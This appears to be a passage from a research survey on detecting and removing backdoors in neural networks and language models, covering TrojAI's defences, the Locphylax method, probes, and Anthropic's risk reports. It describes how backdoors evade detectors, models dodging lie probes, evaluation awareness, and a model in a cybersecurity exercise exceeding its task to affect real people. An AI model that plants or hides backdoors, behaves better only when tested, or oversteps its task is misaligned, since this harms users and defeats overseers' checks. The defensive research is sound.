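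Later work is bringing the constructions closer to real models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* points out that the white-box proof from 2022 covers only single-layer networks with random weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the approach to modern networks, and defences that examine the weights failed against its backdoor in experiments. The paper does not prove that the backdoor is undetectable to someone who sees the whole model, but argues that such a proof would add little in practice if the available defences already fail. That is a fair point about today's defences, though a later one could still succeed.

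*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing time it has. This is consistent with the voting theorem, in which the defender has a randomly chosen trigger to examine.

These results matter most to a buyer who receives a finished model from a supplier they do not trust. A developer checking its own model can consult the training data and earlier versions, but a dishonest supplier can withhold or falsify both.

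## What a defender can do with a detection

Some detectors return only a probability that a model has a backdoor. Others return a string that triggers the backdoor, or a description of the model's goal. With only a probability, a defender can reject the model or investigate further. The defender needs more information, which is often unavailable, to block the attacker's inputs, check a repair or find out where the backdoor came from. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compared detection methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the backdoor itself.

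### Rejecting the model

A buyer who can download another model of similar quality loses little by rejecting a flagged one, and so can tolerate a detector whose alarms are mostly false. A developer who has spent months training a model needs better evidence before discarding it. A working trigger provides that evidence directly, while a recovered objective takes more work to confirm.

Rejecting a backdoored model does not remove the source of the backdoor. If the source is poisoned data, the next model trained on that data may have the backdoor too.

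### Where backdoors enter, and how to trace them

Few developers produce everything that goes into a model. Pretraining text comes largely from the web, where anyone can publish. Many developers also download fine-tuning datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) from public repositories. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all this material. They planned for cases such as an attacker downloading a popular model, adding a trojan and uploading the result under a similar name. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues described in the Microsoft report *Trained to betray* how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code.

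Some popular models are hard to check because their makers openly altered them. *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that somebody has removed their tendency to refuse requests. Some have millions of downloads. Comparing such a model's weights with the original's will always show a difference, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

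A defender who has both the trigger and the training data can search the data for the trigger, remove the poisoned examples, retrain, and warn others who used the same dataset. A description of the model's behaviour can also guide the search. Anthropic's researchers found their faulty translated examples only after seeing Russian mentioned in descriptions of a model's activations.

Tracing a behaviour to its source is harder when no single example clearly shows it. Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda note in *GhostBusters* (2026) that a language model can often pick out the responsible documents if they openly display the behaviour. But a model trained on another model's answers can inherit unwanted traits even after someone has filtered out the obvious examples. Their method, GradDiff, identified a planted trait in a controlled test with poisoned and clean datasets. If the attacker edited the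 weights directly, there are no poisoned examples to find, so the defender depends on records of who changed the model and when.

### How TrojAI scored its defences

A defender may want to keep using a compromised model, either by stopping triggers before they reach it or by changing its weights. TrojAI tested both approaches from its second phase onwards. NIST gave each team's program a set of unlabelled models, sometimes with a few example inputs. The program returned altered models, with or without a filter in front of them, and NIST ran them on clean and triggered inputs. The score, called fidelity, was

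fidelity = (ASR_before − ASR_after) / ASR_before × accuracy_after / accuracy_before,

where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. For clean models, which have no attack to stop, the first factor is 1. For language models, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, takes the place of accuracy.

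### Filtering inputs

A defender who knows the trigger can block every input that contains it, but backdoors often respond to variants of the trigger that an exact filter would miss. TrojAI's teams worked on filters that do not require knowing the trigger.

Some of these filters refuse suspicious inputs, a method Reese and colleagues call sample rejection. The company Peraton's version makes many small changes to clean inputs and records how the model's outputs change. It then does the same with each new input and refuses those for which the outputs change in unusual ways. A Boston University team instead ran an image classifier several times with some neurons randomly switched off. The team assumed this would lower the classifier's confidence less on triggered pictures than on clean ones.

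SRI trained a separate network, PSMA, to make the decision, using 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them trojaned. PSMA compares the classifier's activations on a new picture with its activations on up to 300 clean reference pictures. One version rejects suspicious pictures. Another corrects the activations so that the classifier can still give the right answer. The table compares PSMA with simple pruning, which removes weights, on a different set of image classifiers.

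| Defence | Attack success afterwards | Accuracy, trojaned models | Accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, refusing pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 or 0.97 |

Reese and colleagues give both figures for the last score. Either is excellent, but few defenders have 288 labelled classifiers to learn from. The source of the reference pictures also matters, since attack success rose from 18% to 29% in a separate test when they came from a different domain.

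Input purification alters every input to try to destroy the trigger. The Boston team blurred pictures, because trigger patches tend to have fine, sharp detail. A variant converts the picture into frequencies, deletes the high ones and converts it back. Neither is likely to stop a trigger such as a photo filter, which shifts colours across the whole picture. The nearest equivalent for text would be paraphrasing, which wouldn't remove a trigger that consists of a topic.

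### Repairing the weights

Model correction changes the model itself. With a reconstructed trigger, the defender can find the neurons that it activates and remove them, usually with some further training to restore accuracy. Most of TrojAI's methods had to work without a trigger:

- SEAM, by the Peraton and Indiana teams, trains the model on clean inputs with random labels until it forgets both its task and the backdoor. It then teaches the task again from a small set of correctly labelled examples, which do not contain the trigger.
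- ETF-FT, from San Diego, starts from the observation that trojans disturb a symmetry that normally develops in a network's weights and activations. It overwrites the last layer with a fixed symmetric pattern and retrains the other layers on a little clean data.
- SRI's Tele-LoRA is for language models. A small network, trained on models with known trojans, receives a suspect model's activations on harmless sentences and predicts a correction to its weights.

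The results on language models were poor. On a leaderboard from late 2024, the best entry had a fidelity of 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66% of the time after its repair. The entry that weakened the triggers most reduced their success rate to about 40%, but it also cut the MMLU score to 25%, the score expected from guessing among four answers.

The best entry's fidelity score of 0.52 overstates how well it did. The leaderboard's averages imply that about 57% of the models were trojaned. If fidelity is averaged over all the models, a program that returned every model unchanged would have scored 1 on the clean ones and 0 on the rest, or about 0.43 overall.

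Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. The methods can reduce the threat, but a defender cannot be certain that nothing remains. NIST could measure what remained because it had planted the triggers. A defender who does not know the trigger cannot calculate the attack success rate before or after a repair, and so cannot tell whether the repair worked. Reese and colleagues add that most methods rely on rules of thumb that an attacker can adapt to, and they call for more methods with mathematical guarantees.

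### Planting backdoors to remove one

Locphylax, a later method from *Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), has done much better on language models. It removes an unknown backdoor by first planting known ones. The defender needs white-box access and some clean training data, but no information about the trigger or the target behaviour.

In one test, the attacker had trained a Qwen model to begin its answers with "Aha" whenever the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". The defender, who did not know this, fine-tuned the model to answer "What can I say" to prompts containing either of two new triggers, "Make life better" and "Ahihihihihi". This first stage minimises

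L = L_answers + α·L_cluster.

L_answers is the usual training loss on clean examples and examples with the two new triggers. L_cluster measures how far the last-layer activations for each new trigger lie from the centres of both triggers' groups, so minimising it pulls the groups together. The number α keeps the two terms at a similar scale.

After this stage, the attacker's trigger also tended to produce the defender's harmless answer, and its last-layer activations were close to those of the new triggers. In the second stage, the defender trains the model to answer normally when the new triggers are present. Because the attacker's trigger now acts much like the new ones, this training also corrects the model's response to it.

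Lin and colleagues tested the method on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, using triggers that were a word, a sentence or a paragraph long. Before any defence was applied, each trigger worked at least 88% of the time. The table gives the average attack success rate after each defence.

| Defence | Mistral | Llama 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on clean examples | 41.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
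| Distillation | 60.1% | 55.3% | 89.3% |
| PDB, which adds defensive backdoors | 39.9% | 18.1% | 39.0% |
| Fine-Mixing, which blends in a clean model's weights | 18.7% | 27.5% | 9.4% |
| Locphylax | 5.9% | 2.9% | 4.4% |

Fine-tuning on clean examples had little effect on two of the three models, just as safety training failed to remove sleeper agents. Locphylax averaged 4.41%, and the models' accuracy on their ordinary task stayed, on average, within half a percentage point of the best competing method's. The abstract reports an advantage of 28.1% to 69.3% over earlier methods, but Fine-Mixing averaged 18.5%, only 14 points higher than Locphylax.

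An experiment on the Qwen model supports the explanation. Lin and colleagues disabled individual attention heads in the layers that mattered most for the backdoor. This lowered the original trigger's success rate by 40% on average before the new triggers were added, and by 94% afterwards. The most important layer for the original trigger also moved from the 18th to the 4th, which was the most important layer for the new triggers too. The original and new backdoors had apparently come to share a mechanism.

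Locphylax also removed backdoors that came from direct weight edits or reinforcement learning, with success rates of at most 8.25% afterwards. At a remaining rate of 4.41%, an attacker who could try 16 prompts would still have slightly better than even odds of at least one success, if attempts were independent. The main tests used sentiment classification, where the bad output was a fixed phrase. It is less clear whether a backdoor with a variable target, such as insecure code, would merge with one that produces "What can I say".

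A defender could apply Locphylax to every downloaded model without running a detector first, much as testers can train every model on one correct answer in case it is sandbagging. But the defender would then not learn which models someone had attacked or who supplied them.

### What the trigger adds

Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models, with up to 8 billion weights each, by adding directions to the models' activations as they ran, without retraining. One direction, derived from the six simple questions that Anthropic had used for its sleeper-agent probes, worked no better than random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models.

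A similar probe detected triggered prompts almost perfectly in Anthropic's experiment, but this does not show that changing the probe's direction would stop the backdoor. A direction can vary with whether a backdoor fires without causing it to fire, just as silencing a smoke alarm does not put out the fire.

A direction built from the trigger worked better. Harabor and colleagues point out that a user would not normally know the trigger. Trigger reconstruction could help find it. A defender who has the trigger can also train the model directly on triggered prompts paired with good answers, and can measure whether a repair worked.

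A repair based on an approximate trigger could narrow the backdoor instead of removing it, as adversarial training sometimes did with the sleeper agents. The defender should therefore test the repaired model on variants of the trigger that were not used in the repair.

Knowing only the bad behaviour helps a defender less. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the circumstances that trigger a known bad action. They succeeded on models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

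A repaired model can also look better than it is. Harabor and colleagues found that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. TrojAI's score for language models depends on such a test, so it may miss the same kind of damage. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined methods meant to make models forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. A backdoor repair could fail in the same way, so that some other input could still trigger the bad behaviour.

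### Training against a detector

Researchers who publish a detector have to state when it works, and attackers can read those conditions. BAIT requires a target with more or less fixed wording. Weight comparison requires a clean base model, and Microsoft's scanner requires a model that can repeat the examples from which it learned its backdoor. An attacker can look for a backdoor that breaks one of these conditions, but a defender can choose a second method that does not depend on that condition. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their findings on how backdoors merge could help someone build stealthier ones.

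Publishing attacks can help defenders. Zeng, Severi and colleagues, in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026), recommend auditing model weights like code. Without using a reference model, their detectors flagged 91.4% of altered models and 9.7% of unaltered ones. If one model in 100 had been altered this way, about 9% of the flagged models would be altered. The detectors could therefore help a defender choose which models to inspect, but a flag alone could not establish that a model had been altered.

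Developers face a related problem when they use a detector in training. If a developer penalises every answer that a lie probe flags, the model can avoid the penalty either by becoming honest or by lying with activations that the probe does not detect. The model that summarised loan applications did something similar when it kept its bias and changed its wording.

The same applies to written reasoning. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, thezvi objects that training exposed the models' reasoning to grading pressure "quite a lot". A monitor that reads such reasoning may then flag less, whether or not the model's aims have improved.

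A developer can reduce this risk by keeping some detectors out of training and using them only for a final check. That protection weakens if the developer keeps adjusting the model until it passes. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 judged that there was little significant risk of this kind. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview discusses this risk separately from the model's ability to keep secrets.

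### How one developer used the results

Before releasing a model, Anthropic checks it for misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with what its developers intended. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic used simulated scenarios, studies of the model's activations, monitoring of pilot use and outside testing, and reported finding no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic gave such an assessment about as much weight as its experience with earlier models. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model, and concluded that severe misalignment that affected a model's behaviour generally, and that the company did not know about, was "very unlikely". Anthropic judged that its experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment, which searched for hidden aims, each made such misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with deliberately adversarial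 training and its review of how it had trained these models each made it "somewhat unlikely". The assessment and the experience with earlier models are not fully independent evidence, since a developer knows that its earlier models were safe partly because similar assessments found nothing.

Misalignment that appears only in some contexts is closer to a backdoor. For this kind, Anthropic instead claimed that the expected harm was low. It listed as a limitation of the report that such misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than it expected. It also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed.

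Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". Anthropic attributed the higher rating to increased uncertainty, which it had already discussed in the August report, but still released the model. The uncertainty came from recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, not from a detector's alarm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes one such case. AISI gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

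For Mythos 5.2, released in November, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the transcripts of its automated audits. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10 for signs that the model had internally treated the situation as a test. A score of 6 or more meant the tools connected this to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

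cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. If the model behaved better because it suspected a test, the audit would make it look safer than it is in use. If the awareness affected only harmless choices, the audit could still be sound. Without that estimate, a reader of the system card cannot tell how far to discount a reassuring result.
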